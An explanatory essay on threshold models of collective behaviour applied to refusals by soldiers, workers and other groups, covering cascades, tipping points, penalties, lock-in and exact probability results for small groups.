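# Threshold Models of Collective Refusal: How Refusals Spread and How Far They Can Be Predicted

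## What a threshold model is, and what it means for a whole group to refuse

A threshold model is used to calculate how many members of a group will do something when each of them waits to see how many others do it first. The standard version comes from *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) by the American sociologist Mark Granovetter, who used riots as his running example and suggested strikes, voting and migration as others. The same reasoning applies to refusals, because soldiers who may refuse to fire, workers who may refuse to work and banks that may refuse to lend all have reason to look at what their peers are doing before deciding.

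Suppose an officer orders ten soldiers to fire on a crowd, and most of them would rather not. One will refuse whatever the others do. Two will refuse once they see one refusal, and another once he sees two. A fifth needs to see four refusals, two need to see six, one needs seven and one needs eight. The last will fire whatever the others do. When the first soldier refuses, the two who needed one refusal follow. That makes three, so the soldier who needed two also refuses. His refusal is the fourth, which brings in the fifth soldier. The refusals stop there because the next two soldiers need to see six, so the remaining five soldiers fire.

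Each soldier's number is his threshold, the number or share of others who must have refused before he does. The soldier with a threshold of zero is an instigator. The ten thresholds form the threshold distribution F, where F(x) is the share of the group whose threshold is x or lower. Here F(4) is one half. The seed is the people who refuse at the start, by their own choice or because an experimenter placed them there. A cascade is a run of refusals in which earlier ones bring about later ones. Five refusals are an equilibrium, a level at which nobody else joins and nobody leaves.

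A single misunderstanding could push the number of refusals past five. Suppose the soldier with a threshold of eight has a jammed rifle, and his comrades think he is refusing to fire. They now see six refusals. The two soldiers with thresholds of six join, followed by the one with a threshold of seven. By the time the rifle works again, its owner sees eight others refusing, so he refuses too. Nine soldiers now refuse, which is also an equilibrium. Six is the tipping point in this unit, the level past which a small cascade becomes a large one. (Writers also use the term for the value of some outside condition, such as the severity of punishment, at which the same jump occurs.) Nine out of ten counts as system-wide refusal, which means refusal by all or nearly all members of a group of decision makers, whatever the cause.

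The cascade would also reach nine men without an accident if one of the two soldiers with a threshold of six had a threshold of five instead. This would lower the average threshold only from 4.5 to 4.4, counting the man who always fires as a ten. An officer could therefore know his men's average threshold very well and still be badly wrong about what they would do.

### What the model requires

Granovetter's threshold model applies when people choose between two exclusive alternatives and the costs and benefits to each person depend partly on how many others choose the same way. A person's threshold is the point at which the perceived benefits of acting begin to exceed the perceived costs. Because a threshold combines costs and benefits, two people can share one and have little else in common. A soldier who abhors an order but dreads a court-martial may need four others to refuse before he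 does, and so may one who mildly dislikes the order and has little fear of the consequences.

A threshold depends on the situation as well as the person. In Granovetter's account, a person's threshold can change from one riot to the next, and a soldier who would refuse early under one commander might refuse late or never under another. The model only requires thresholds to stay constant until the process finishes. A person's threshold also doesn't show whether they think the action is right. Granovetter gives the example of a group of delinquent boys interviewed by the sociologist David Matza. Most of them thought stealing was wrong and did not especially want to do it, but none could say so without losing face, so each went along once others had begun. People can likewise join a refusal they think is wrong to avoid losing face.

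The model also requires that, as the number of participants rises, each person's net benefit from joining change sign only once, from negative to positive. Granovetter imagined cautious people who join a riot when half the crowd has joined and leave when it passes 90 per cent, for fear that so large a riot will bring official reprisals. If a group has enough such people, participation can swing back and forth without settling.

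The simple model also assumes that everyone can see everyone else. In *Exact Solution of Granovetter's Threshold Model for a Finite Population*, the physicist José Fontanari (2026) describes the original as fully connected, with each member giving equal weight to every other, friend or stranger. People also need time to see what others do. *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, the economist Thomas Schelling's (1973) study of either-or choices such as deserting from the army, points out that people can adjust continuously to one another when a choice is visible, repeated and easy to reverse, but that they often make once-for-all choices without knowing what others will do. Soldiers ordered to fire a volley on the count of three face such a choice. They can only guess at one another's intentions, and there are no earlier refusals for the model to count.

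### Where refusal fits, and where it fits badly

Refusal meets the second of Granovetter's conditions mainly because each person is less likely to be punished as more people refuse. An officer can easily arrest one soldier but can hardly arrest a whole regiment. Granovetter observed that a rioter's chance of arrest falls as the riot grows, and Jehiel and Leduc (2026) build a formal model on this point in *On dynamic deterrence in collective protests*. In their model, activists join a protest at different moments while a government chooses when to repress it. Punishment no longer deters once the protest passes a certain size, so the government has reason to wait only while the threat still works.

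Refusing together protects people only while enough of them keep refusing. *Problem of Solidarity* (2018), a study of the British sailors' mutiny at the Nore in 1797, reports that earlier mutinies had shown a united front to be the seamen's best protection. At the Nore, defections ended the mutiny before the government had fired a shot. The men won no concessions, and the authorities sent hundreds of them to courts-martial and hanged more than two dozen supposed ringleaders. Granovetter's simplest version of the model doesn't allow for people dropping out, so it fits the growth of such a mutiny better than its collapse. The hangings also suggest that instigators are scarce because the first people to refuse are the easiest to identify afterwards.

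A second reason is that the order can succeed only if enough soldiers obey it. A handful of soldiers cannot disperse a large crowd, and anyone who fires when most of his unit has refused takes on the guilt and the danger for no result. *Collective Action and Constraints on Repression at the Endgame*, a game-theoretic study, makes this argument about regimes facing strong dissent. Repression then becomes a coordination game, in which an act is worthwhile only if enough others do the same, and agents who expect their colleagues to disobey will disobey too. A leader who expects this is less likely to give the order. If that is right, some of the most complete refusals are missing from the historical record because no leader gave the order.

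Other refusals fit the model poorly. When an action needs everyone's consent, as when two officers must both turn a key, a single refusal stops it, so the outcome depends only on whether the group contains an instigator, someone with a threshold of zero. If each of ten people independently has a 5 per cent chance of being an instigator, the group has about a 40 per cent chance of containing at least one, and no cascade is needed.

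Secrecy can also stop refusal from spreading, because one refusal can set off another only if people can detect it or at least infer it from its consequences. A soldier who aims over the heads of the crowd has refused, but the man beside him cannot tell. Schelling distinguished choices that are necessarily visible, such as resigning in protest, from those people can reveal or conceal, such as carrying a loaded gun, and from those nobody could prove even if they wanted to. Granovetter noted that when people hide what they have done, enough of them may have acted to pass many thresholds, but those who would have followed do not know it and so do not act.

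In other cases, each person would prefer to leave the refusing to somebody else. Suppose a firm would hire more staff if enough of its workers turned down overtime. Every worker gains from the hiring, but gains more by taking the overtime while colleagues refuse it. Schelling analysed cases like this, in which one choice is better for the individual whatever the others do. He defined k as the size of the smallest coalition whose members are better off than if nobody cooperated. This differs from a threshold, which marks the point at which a person wants to join, because at k each member would still rather be outside the coalition. Since watching others refuse will not bring anyone in, such a group needs an agreement and some means of enforcing it.

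### From neighbourhoods to strikes

The idea that each person has a limit, and that other people's choices can push them past it, came out of work on racial segregation in American cities. Schelling developed it for the RAND Corporation and published a fuller version as *Dynamic Models of Segregation* (1971). In one of its models, each resident of a neighbourhood has a limit on the proportion of neighbours of the other colour they will accept. When the proportion passes the limit of the least tolerant resident, that person leaves, which shifts the proportion further and may push the next person out. Schelling took the word "tipping" from the political scientist Morton Grodzins, who had written in 1957 of a tipping point for white Americans, commonly estimated at 20 per cent black residents in some eastern cities.

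Schelling's analysis undercut that estimate. In *Models of Segregation*, a RAND memorandum, Schelling (1969) had already found no important jump that must occur at 20 per cent. He added in the 1971 paper that if most people can tolerate about 20 per cent, the neighbourhood will tend to tip at some quite different figure. The tipping point depends on how limits are distributed across the group and cannot be inferred from the typical member's limit. Schelling also found that the same people with the same limits can settle into several different stable outcomes. A fully segregated area can stay segregated even when many outsiders would be content to live there if others from their group did too, since without concerted action "somebody has to move first and nobody will". Similarly, a unit with many reluctant soldiers can keep obeying if none of them will refuse first.

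Granovetter acknowledged the earlier work on neighbourhoods and applied its idea to other settings. He objected to explanations that infer a crowd's motives from its behaviour by assuming that if most people joined a riot, most must have come to approve of it. He thought threshold models were most useful where the average preference strongly favours an action but nobody takes it. In his best-known example, replacing one person in a crowd of a hundred cuts the number of rioters from a hundred to one, even though the crowd's preferences have barely changed. He listed strikes as an application because being one of only a few strikers is risky, especially for people who are easy to fire. He therefore expected teachers without tenure to have higher thresholds than teachers with it.

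Schelling and Granovetter used very similar mathematics to answer different questions. *Notes for a history of the critical mass model*, a survey of this literature, contrasts Granovetter's paper with Schelling's book of the same year, *Micromotives and Macrobehavior*. Schelling solved for static equilibria, which are all the levels of participation that would sustain themselves once reached, and his main finding was that there may be several. Granovetter started from a group in which nobody has acted and followed participation until it stopped changing. For the ten soldiers, Schelling's method gives both five and nine, while Granovetter's gives only five. (The contrast is less sharp for Schelling's 1971 paper, which does follow people in and out of the neighbourhood.) Granovetter's starting point is natural for a first order to a unit that has always obeyed. It could mislead for a unit in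 which nine men refused yesterday, because those nine may start today already refusing.

### Three routes to the same result

If an entire unit refused to fire, it could have happened in three ways. The soldiers may have refused independently, for unrelated reasons. They may have responded to a shared cause, which is a reason that makes many people refuse at once without influencing one another. For example, the order may have been plainly illegal, or their training may have taught them all to reject orders of that kind. Or there may have been a cascade, in which some soldiers refused because others had.

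When soldiers decide independently, they seldom all refuse. If each has a 90 per cent chance of refusing, all ten soldiers in a group will refuse about 35 per cent of the time, and all hundred in a company about once in 38,000 occasions. Around ninety of the hundred would refuse nearly every time, which may be close enough to "all" for most purposes, but only because each soldier was so likely to refuse. If each had a 50 per cent chance, ninety refusals in a hundred would practically never happen. A shared cause can make unanimous refusal far more common. If there is a 90 per cent chance that the cause is present, and everyone refuses when it is, the whole group refuses nine times in ten, whatever its size. When the cause is absent, perhaps nobody refuses.

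Granovetter treated the shared cause as the limiting case of his theory. He used the sociologist Max Weber's example of people in a street who all put up umbrellas when a shower begins, reacting to the rain and not each other. He wrote that the threshold model is of little interest, and has in effect failed, where most thresholds are at 0 or 100 per cent. He added that even in the rain some people surely take a cue from those around them, and that having a bad cold or wearing a suit that must not get wet lowers a person's threshold.

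Which route a group takes matters to anyone who wants to prevent a refusal or bring one about. An officer can stop a cascade by posting his men out of sight of one another or by removing the instigator beforehand. Neither measure addresses a shared cause, and hiding the men from one another does not prevent independent refusals. Observers cannot tell from the final count which route a group took. They need evidence about timing or about who could see whom.

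Often the answer will be a mixture. Suppose the ten soldiers hear a rumour that courts-martial have turned lenient, and it lowers every threshold above zero by one, except that of the man who always fires. Three soldiers now refuse without waiting for anyone else, and the rumour by itself accounts for two of them. Their refusals bring in the man who now needs one, then the man who needs three, and the cascade continues to nine. Without the rumour, it would have stopped at five.

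## From the distribution of thresholds to the final number of refusers

Anyone who knows a group's threshold distribution F can calculate a cascade round by round. Suppose a share r(t) of the group is refusing in round t. The people refusing in the next round will be those whose thresholds are at or below r(t), and F(r(t)) is by definition their share. Granovetter therefore wrote the process as

r(t + 1) = F(r(t)).

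For the ten soldiers, F(0) is 0.1 because one man refuses alone. F(0.1) is 0.3, F(0.3) is 0.4, F(0.4) is 0.5, and F(0.5) is also 0.5. The number of refusers therefore rises from 0 to 1, 3, 4 and then 5, where it stops. An equilibrium is any level r at which F(r) = r, meaning that the people refusing are exactly those whom that level of refusal is enough to persuade. Five refusals are an equilibrium, and so are nine, because F(0.9) is 0.9.

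A group that starts with nobody refusing always stops at its lowest equilibrium. F never falls as r rises, because anyone who would refuse after seeing ten refusals would also refuse after seeing eleven. If r is below an equilibrium r*, then F(r) is at most F(r*), which equals r*, so the number of refusers cannot pass r*. *Threshold Models* (2009), a university teaching chapter, proves that a group of n people settles within n rounds.

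Real people reconsider at different times, not all at once in rounds. If nobody withdraws a refusal, the order in which they decide affects how long the cascade takes but not the final number of refusers.

### Stable and unstable equilibria

The same calculation can be done on a graph. The horizontal axis is the share now refusing, and the curve F gives the share that will refuse in the next round. A 45-degree line marks the points where the two shares are equal. A vertical line from the current share meets the curve at the height of the next round's share, and a horizontal line from there meets the 45-degree line directly above that share on the horizontal axis. Repeating these steps from each new share draws a staircase between the curve and the 45-degree line. The staircase climbs as long as the curve is above the 45-degree line and ends where the curve first crosses below it.

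Whether a group returns to an equilibrium after a small disturbance depends on the slope of F there, which measures how many people have thresholds close to that level. If a misunderstanding adds a few refusals, the excess in the next round is roughly the slope times the original excess. With a slope of 0.6, ten extra refusals become six, then about four, and the group soon returns to the equilibrium. With a slope of 1.5, they become fifteen, then more than twenty, and the group keeps moving further away. A shortfall shrinks or grows in the same way. An equilibrium is stable if the slope is below 1, where the curve crosses the line from above, and unstable if the slope is above 1.

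An unstable equilibrium between two stable ones is a tipping point. *Threshold Models* gives an example with ten people, nine with thresholds of 2, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 5, 6 and 8, and one who never takes part. In each round, everyone decides again based on the previous round's total. The tipping point is a total of four, which stays at four if nothing disturbs it. With one more person, the total rises to seven, then eight, then nine. With one fewer, it falls to two, then one, then zero.

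Granovetter and Soong (1986), in *Threshold Models of Interpersonal Effects in Consumer Demand*, a study of buyers who copy other buyers, note that nobody should expect to observe an unstable equilibrium, because anything near it moves away. A group's tipping point is an unstable equilibrium, so it is hard to infer from a record of past refusals, which will mostly show the levels at which the group settled.

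### Two crowds that differ by one person

Granovetter's crowd of a hundred potential rioters has one person with a threshold of 0, one with a threshold of 1, and so on up to 99. If we count people instead of shares, F(0) is 1, F(1) is 2 and F(2) is 3. The curve stays one person above the 45-degree line, so each rioter brings in one more until all hundred have joined.

Granovetter then replaced the person whose threshold is 1 with someone whose threshold is 2. F(0) and F(1) are now both 1, so the riot ends with one rioter. The average threshold rises only from 49.5 to 49.51. He imagined newspapers describing the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a troublemaker break a window, although 99 of the hundred people are the same.

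The second crowd is also very close to a full riot. F(2) is 3, as before, so if people wrongly believed that a second person had joined, all hundred would end up taking part. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, Macy and Evtushenko (2020) state that a cascade reaches everybody only if, at every level L from zero to one short of the whole group, more than L people have thresholds of L or lower. Failing this condition at any one level stops the cascade. They also describe a group in which everyone has a threshold of 1, so all are keen to act but nobody goes first.

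Evenly spread thresholds are an unusually delicate case because, in a very large group, they make F(r) equal to r everywhere. Every level of participation is therefore an equilibrium, and Fontanari notes that the final number then depends only on the size of the seed. Because a reader could reasonably suspect that his result depends on this artificial arrangement, Granovetter turned to the normal distribution, the bell curve, in which most thresholds lie near the average.

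### The same average with a wider spread

Granovetter kept the average threshold at 25 per cent and varied only the standard deviation, which measures how widely thresholds spread around the average. He treated thresholds below zero as zero, and people with thresholds above 100 never join. As the standard deviation increases from zero, the final number of rioters rises slowly to about six in a hundred, then jumps to nearly a hundred at a standard deviation of about 12.2. In a very large crowd, about 4 per cent end up rioting at a standard deviation of 12 and practically everyone does at 12.3, although the share of instigators hardly differs, at 1.9 and 2.1 per cent.

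The figure of 12.2 follows from the graph. When the spread is small, the curve crosses the 45-degree line at three equilibria: a low stable one, a middle unstable one and a high stable one. As the spread grows, the two lower crossings move towards each other. They merge when the curve just touches the line, where the two have the same height and slope. At any larger spread, only the high equilibrium remains.

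Let z be the distance of that point from the average, measured in standard deviations, so that r = 25 + σz, where σ is the standard deviation. Write φ for the height of the standard bell curve and Φ for the area under it to the left of a point. Equal heights mean that r = 100Φ(z). Equal slopes mean that 100φ(z)/σ = 1, or σ = 100φ(z). Putting these together gives

Φ(z) = 0.25 + zφ(z).

The solution is z ≈ −1.54. The bell curve's height there is about 0.122, so the critical standard deviation is 12.2, and at that point 6.2 per cent of people refuse or riot.

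Granovetter saw no obvious sociological counterpart to the mathematics. The change in the crowd would be so small that nobody would think it caused what followed. If the spread of thresholds keeps growing, participation slowly declines again towards 50 per cent, because more and more people have thresholds above 100 and will never join. More diversity of opinion therefore helps a cascade to start but eventually limits how many people join it.

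### How large a penalty stops a refusal

Suppose a large railway orders its drivers to work a new roster, and each morning the drivers learn what share of them refused the day before. Their thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25 per cent and a standard deviation of 15 points. About 5 per cent are instigators and refuse on the first day. On the second day, the 9 per cent of drivers with thresholds of 5 per cent or lower refuse. The share refusing rises to 14, 23, 46 and 92 per cent over the next four days, and on the seventh day practically everyone refuses.

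Now suppose the company had announced a fine at the start that raised every driver's threshold by the same amount. This would move the whole curve F to the right. The table gives the percentage of drivers refusing for fines of different sizes.

| Average threshold | Day 1 | Day 3 | Day 6 | Final level | Days to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 (no fine) | 4.8 | 14.1 | 91.8 | 100 | 7 |
| 28 | 3.1 | 6.1 | 9.5 | 100 | 14 |
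| 29 | 2.7 | 4.7 | 6.0 | 100 | about 50 |
| 30 | 2.3 | 3.7 | 4.2 | 4.4 | levels off |

A fine that raises thresholds by four points delays the refusal but does not reduce the final number of refusers, while one that raises them by five points stops the refusal at about 4 per cent. The tangency calculation puts the tipping point at an average threshold of 29.1. A company that tried the smaller fine first would see no effect on the final number and might wrongly conclude that fines do not work.

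The cascade slows down near the tipping point because the curve runs only slightly above the 45-degree line there, so the steps of the staircase are tiny until it has passed through the gap. With an average threshold of 29, total participation over the first six days is 2.7, 4.0, 4.7, 5.3, 5.7 and 6.0 per cent. Most people would think this refusal was coming to an end. *From Critical Transitions to Sustainability Transformations* (2026), a review of sudden changes in social and natural systems, similarly warns that participation can look stable at a low level before it rises rapidly. The size of the latest increase is therefore a poor guide to whether a refusal is over.

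The example assumes that the fine raises everyone's threshold equally, but real penalties may affect people differently. Granovetter pointed out that when police arrive at a riot in force, taking part becomes less attractive to most people, but some with strong convictions may find it more worthwhile. Suppose the fine raises the drivers' average threshold to 30 but also makes their thresholds more varied, increasing the standard deviation from 15 to 16. The refusal then spreads to almost everyone despite the fine, because 16 is above the critical standard deviation, which is about 15.7 when the average is 30.

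The company could dismiss drivers instead of deterring them. If it dismissed only the 5 per cent who would refuse alone, and the others' thresholds stayed the same, nobody would refuse on the first day, so nobody would follow. But a false rumour that 7 or 8 per cent were refusing would still set off the full cascade. The dismissals might also anger the remaining drivers enough to lower their thresholds.

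*Threshold Models* works through a more drastic removal and suggests that similar reasoning lay behind the Soviet policy of exiling dissidents to Siberia. In its example, two thirds of a group take part until a leader removes everyone with a threshold below one half. This removes so many participants that only 24 per cent of the remaining members are taking part immediately afterwards. Participation then falls to zero, because everyone left will take part only if at least half the group does. Few employers could copy the method, since the leader has to remove 56 per cent of the group.

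### How many committed refusers it takes

Organisers can work on the same curve from the other side by recruiting people who will refuse whatever happens. If these people make up a share s of the group and the thresholds of everyone else follow F, the equilibrium condition becomes

r = s + (1 − s)F(r).

In a later 2026 paper with Bianca Ishikawa, Fontanari solved this for a humped distribution with most thresholds near one half, for which F(r) = 3r² − 2r³. By their formula, a seed of 5 per cent leads to about 6 per cent taking part, a seed of 10 per cent to about 17 per cent, and a seed of 11 per cent to about 22 per cent. The tipping point is a seed of one ninth, or 11.1 per cent. At exactly that size the cascade stops at 25 per cent, and with any larger seed it reaches everyone.

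The first 10 points of seed bring in fewer than 7 points of followers, while the eleventh raises the total by almost 6 points. This happens because each committed refuser persuades a few others, who persuade a few more, and successive rounds shrink more slowly as the slope of the curve approaches 1. An organiser who judged the value of another recruit by the effect of the early ones would give up too soon.

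The one-ninth figure is specific to that distribution, not a general rule about committed minorities. *A network-based microfoundation of Granovetter's threshold model for social tipping* (2019) includes both people who always act and people who never do. In its model, the jump occurs when those who always act make up roughly 15 to 22 per cent of the population, provided that at least about half the population is capable of acting. These figures depend on the model's settings.

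### Why restoring a penalty may not restore obedience

With an average threshold of 30, the drivers have two stable levels of refusal, 4.4 per cent and practically 100 per cent, and an unstable level between them at about 13.4 per cent. The stable level they reach depends on what share of them are refusing at the start, and therefore on what happened before.

Suppose the fine is in force and 4.4 per cent are refusing. The company then suspends the fine, and the average threshold drops to 25. Refusals rise to 8.5 per cent after one day, 13.5 after two and 22 after three. If the company restores the fine after one day, refusals gradually fall back to 4.4 per cent. If it waits three days, they keep rising until everyone refuses, even though the fine is the same as before.

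Once everyone is refusing, a driver with a threshold of 30 or even 60 per cent sees far more refusals than he needs, so the fine has to raise thresholds a long way before anyone goes back to work. The high equilibrium disappears only when the average threshold passes 70.9 per cent, by the same tangency calculation applied to the upper end of the curve. Reversing the refusal therefore takes a rise of about 46 points, although a rise of just over 4 would have prevented it. This dependence on history is called hysteresis, or lock-in when a group is stuck at its new level.

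Granovetter and Soong found that a firm whose customers copy one another could cut its price briefly, push sales past the unstable level, then restore the old price and keep the new customers. They added that the higher the firm sets the price, the closer the unstable level comes to the upper stable level, so a small disturbance can undo the gain. The drivers would face the same risk under a severe fine. With an average threshold of 60, a complete refusal would hold, but it would collapse if the share refusing ever fell below about 66 per cent.

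Aguilar-Velázquez, Boyer and Boyer (2025), in *Modeling revolutions in networked societies*, offer a different reason for lock-in. They simulated a population in which rebels can spread rebellion to their contacts and oppressors can remove active rebels. Rebels who share an active contact can form new ties with each other. Some of these ties persist after a large mobilisation, and the authorities then need harsher repression than before to regain control. They built the model partly to explain why repression in Tunisia eventually became more severe than it had been before the 2010–11 uprising. The simulation shows that new ties could have this effect, but it is weak evidence that they did, because it was designed with that outcome in mind. Lock-in also does not require new ties, since it arises in the drivers' example, where thresholds are fixed and everyone watches everyone else.

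### Refusals that people can take back

The discussion of how obedience returns has so far assumed that a refuser can reverse his decision. A driver who refuses today's shift can work tomorrow's, but one who resigns in protest usually cannot return. If the refusals in the last example were resignations, restoring the fine after one day would keep the number of refusers at 8.5 per cent instead of reducing it to 4.4. If every driver had resigned, no fine would bring them back.

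In Granovetter's simplest model, people who start refusing never stop. This assumption does not affect the result when a cascade starts with no refusers and thresholds are fixed, because the number of refusers never falls and so nobody has a reason to stop. It matters when conditions change during the cascade, such as when a penalty is introduced, people realise that a rumour they believed is false, or an offer persuades some refusers to stop.

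If refusal is permanent, the final number also depends on who makes up the seed. Suppose three of the ten people from *Threshold Models* refuse at the start. If they are the three easiest to persuade, with thresholds of 2, 3 and 4, nobody else joins and the total stays at three. If they have thresholds of 5, 6 and 8, the two people with thresholds of 2 and 3 join at once. That makes five, which brings in four more and raises the total to nine. An organiser who can recruit only a limited number of people may therefore do better to choose some who would otherwise have held out.

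People may also stop refusing when numbers grow too large, like Granovetter's cautious rioters. A driver might go back to work once four fifths of his colleagues have refused, because he thinks the company will give way without him. Such people have an upper threshold as well as a lower one. Granovetter and Soong account for this by subtracting the distribution of upper thresholds from the distribution of lower ones. In their illustration, 45 per cent of men wear narrow ties. At that level, 60 per cent have passed their lower thresholds, but 25 per cent have also passed their upper ones, so 35 per cent wear narrow ties in the next period.

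The resulting curve can slope downwards, in which case participation overshoots its equilibrium. In an example from *Threshold Models*, participation goes from 20 per cent to 60, 80, 70 and 75, and approaches 73. It settles because the slope at the equilibrium is −0.5, and any slope between −1 and 1 makes an equilibrium stable. If the slope is steeper than −1, participation swings between two levels indefinitely. Even steeper slopes produce cycles of four levels, then eight, and eventually movements that look random, although the model contains no randomness. Refusal can therefore rise and fall from day to day without anyone's opinions changing.

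There is some evidence that upper thresholds exist. In *Enough but not too many*, Alipour, Dokshin and colleagues (2024) compared models with and without upper thresholds on Twitter activity about the discovery of the Higgs boson in July 2012. They estimated users' thresholds from earlier activity and used them to predict the amount of later activity. The model with upper thresholds predicted better in 16 of 19 test periods, and its advantage was greatest after interest had peaked. It also did better on posts about a horse race and about COVID-19 vaccination in China.

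This supports the general idea more than its application to refusal. People stop passing on news partly because everyone has heard it, and there is no obvious equivalent for someone disobeying an order. The estimated thresholds also shifted during the week, and the lower ones fell between the start and the peak. Part of the rise in activity may therefore have come from changes in thresholds, which the simple model treats as fixed.

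### What the final number leaves out

Even a correct prediction of how many people will refuse does not show whether refusing is good for them. Granovetter stated explicitly that a person's threshold does not indicate how much they would like or dislike each possible final outcome. Game theory can provide this information because it specifies each person's payoff for every combination of choices. Granovetter replaced those payoffs with one number per person, which made it practical to analyse large groups whose members differ.

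Two workforces could have identical threshold distributions, and both end with everyone refusing, even if one had wanted a complete refusal from the beginning and members of the other joined only for fear of being shunned. Telling them apart would require asking the workers what they wanted.

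## Chance in small groups: why the same population can produce one refuser or a hundred

The calculations so far took a group's thresholds as given. But a committee, a crew or a company is a sample from a larger population, so the thresholds in two groups from the same population differ by chance. This variation matters most when the group is small or close to a tipping point.

Granovetter calculated how chance affects his best-known example. Suppose that 1 per cent of the people in a large city have a threshold of 0, 1 per cent have a threshold of 1, and so on up to 99, and that crowds of 100 form at random. If a crowd has exactly one person at each threshold, everyone riots. But a random crowd has a 0.37 chance of containing nobody with a threshold of 0, in which case nobody riots. It has a further 0.14 chance of containing one person with a threshold of 0 and nobody with a threshold of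 1, in which case only one person riots. About half of all crowds therefore produce one rioter or none, although the city's thresholds stay the same.

Gaps like this are normal. In a random crowd of 100, about 37 of the 100 possible thresholds belong to nobody. A gap doesn't stop a riot from spreading if enough people with lower thresholds have already joined. Three instigators, for example, are enough to bring in someone with a threshold of 3, even if nobody has a threshold of 1 or 2.

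One city may therefore have a large riot and another none by chance. The sociologist Seymour Spilerman found that American cities with larger black populations had more racial disorders between 1961 and 1968, and that few other features of a city made any difference. Granovetter suggested that this was because larger populations had more incidents at which a crowd gathered. If each incident has a 10 per cent chance of becoming a large riot, a town with one incident has a 90 per cent chance of avoiding one, but a city with ten incidents has only a 35 per cent chance. Similarly, an employer with many separate crews is more likely to face a large refusal in at least one of them than an employer with few.

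Granovetter admitted that it may stretch the imagination to treat every crowd as a random sample. That assumption is probably less realistic for a crew or a committee, because somebody chose the members. A commander who picks reliable men for an unpleasant job may leave out every instigator.

### The chance of stopping at each size

Granovetter's figures cover only the two smallest outcomes. In his June 2026 paper, Fontanari derived the chance of every outcome. He placed one instigator in a group of N people and drew the other N − 1 thresholds independently from F. For the cascade to stop at exactly k refusers, the instigator and k − 1 others must carry one another up to k without a break, and everyone else must have a threshold above k. Let Q(k) be the chance that one particular set of k − 1 people completes the climb. Then

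P(k) = C(N − 1, k − 1) × Q(k) × [1 − F(k/N)]^(N − k),

where C(N − 1, k − 1) is the number of ways to choose the k − 1 followers.

Q(1) is 1, because the instigator refuses whatever happens. Q(2) is F(1/N), the chance that one particular colleague needs to see only one refusal. For Q(3), two particular colleagues must join, which happens if both need one refusal, or if one needs one and the other needs two. If both need two, neither joins, even though each would refuse if the other did. The list of successful combinations soon becomes long, so Fontanari used the chances of stopping early instead. A cascade within the set must stop at some size, so Q(k) is 1 minus the chances that it stops at each smaller size.

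If each of the others is equally likely to have any threshold from 1 to N, Q(2) is 1/N and Q(3) is 3/N². The general formula is

Q(k) = k^(k − 2) / N^(k − 1).

In a group of three, the instigator has a 4/9 chance of remaining alone, a 2/9 chance of gaining one follower and a 3/9 chance of gaining two. In a group of any size N, the chance that everyone refuses is 1/N.

In a group of 100, the instigator remains alone 37 per cent of the time, and about two thirds of groups end with five refusers or fewer. At least half the group refuses about 8 per cent of the time, and everyone refuses 1 per cent of the time. The expected share of refusers is approximately √(π/2N), or 12.5 per cent. Few groups end up near that average, and the 8 per cent of groups in which at least fifty people refuse contribute more than half of it. In a group of 10,000, the expected number of refusers rises to about 125,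 but their share falls to 1.25 per cent.

Evenly spread thresholds lie exactly on the boundary between two outcomes. In a very large group, one instigator will set off nearly everyone if slightly more people have low thresholds, and the cascade will die out if slightly fewer do. Fontanari showed that the range of distributions for which the outcome is in doubt narrows in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the size of the group, so it is about ten times as wide for a group of 100 as for a group of 10,000.

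### Parking cars and counting refusals

A union might place one instigator in each depot, but in most groups instigators turn up by luck like everyone else. Suppose that each of N people is equally likely to have any threshold from 0 to N − 1. The chance that they all refuse is

(N + 1)^(N − 1) / N^N,

which is 2.7 per cent for a group of 100.

The top line of this formula comes from a puzzle about parking. N cars drive one after another down a one-way street with N spaces. Each driver goes to their favourite space and, if it is taken, parks in the next free one further on. Drivers who reach the end without finding a space leave. Everyone parks only if at least one driver prefers the first space, at least two prefer one of the first two spaces, and so on. *An Experimental Mathematics Approach to the Area Statistic of Parking Functions* (2018) gives an equivalent form of this condition. Mathematicians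 use the term "parking function" for a list of preferences that lets every driver park.

Each person with threshold T corresponds to a driver who prefers space T + 1. The parking condition then becomes Macy and Evtushenko's condition for a complete cascade, which is that at every level L, more than L people must have thresholds of L or lower. If some spaces remain empty, the number of people who refuse equals the number of cars parked before the first empty space.

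Alan Konheim and Benjamin Weiss counted the parking functions in 1966, as *Exploring Parking Functions* (2024) recounts. Henry Pollak found a shorter proof, which John Riordan credited to him in 1969, according to *A Pollak Proof for the Number of Weakly Increasing Parking Functions* (2025). Pollak added one more space and bent the street into a circle, so that drivers who pass the last space come round to the first. All N cars can now park, and one of the N + 1 spaces stays empty. The spaces on a circle are interchangeable, so each stays empty in an equal share of the (N + 1)^N possible lists of preferences, which is (N + 1)^(N − 1) lists. When the extra space stays empty, no driver wanted it or drove past it, so the same cars would all have parked on the original street. Dividing (N + 1)^(N − 1) by the N^N possible lists for that street gives the chance of full refusal.

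A group of two is small enough to check by hand. The possible pairs of thresholds are 0 and 0, 0 and 1, 1 and 0, and 1 and 1. Both people refuse in the first three cases and neither does in the last. The chance of full refusal is therefore 3/4, which agrees with the formula.

| People in the group | Chance that nobody refuses | Chance that everyone refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 75% |
| 5 | 33% | 41% |
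| 10 | 35% | 24% |
| 100 | 37% | 2.7% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 0.3% |

About three times in four, either everyone in a committee of five refuses or no one does. If one such committee refuses unanimously and another obeys unanimously, there is very little reason to think that their members came from different populations.

A group of 100 has a 2.7 per cent chance of full refusal when its instigators arrive by luck, but only 1 per cent in Fontanari's version, even though that version guarantees an instigator. His figure is lower because everyone else needs to see at least one refusal, whereas a group with thresholds from 0 to 99 may contain several instigators. Replacing one random member of such a group with a guaranteed instigator would nearly double its chance of full refusal, to 5.3 per cent.

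### Starting with more than one refuser

Ishikawa and Fontanari, in their August 2026 paper, extended the exact solution from a single instigator to a seed of M people. When the other thresholds are equally likely to be anything from 1 to N, their formula gives a very simple result:

chance that everyone refuses = M/N.

Ten committed refusers in a group of 100 therefore have a 10 per cent chance of getting everybody else to refuse, and twenty have a 20 per cent chance. The chance rises in proportion to the number of committed refusers, with no tipping point.

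The humped distribution from the previous section has a tipping point at a seed of one ninth, where refusal in an infinitely large group would stop at 25 per cent. Real groups have slightly more or slightly fewer people with low thresholds than the population does, and at the tipping point this difference is enough to decide the outcome. As groups get larger, the share of groups that stall near 25 per cent approaches one half, and the rest go on to full refusal. The average level of refusal approaches 62.5 per cent, though none of these groups ends near that level.

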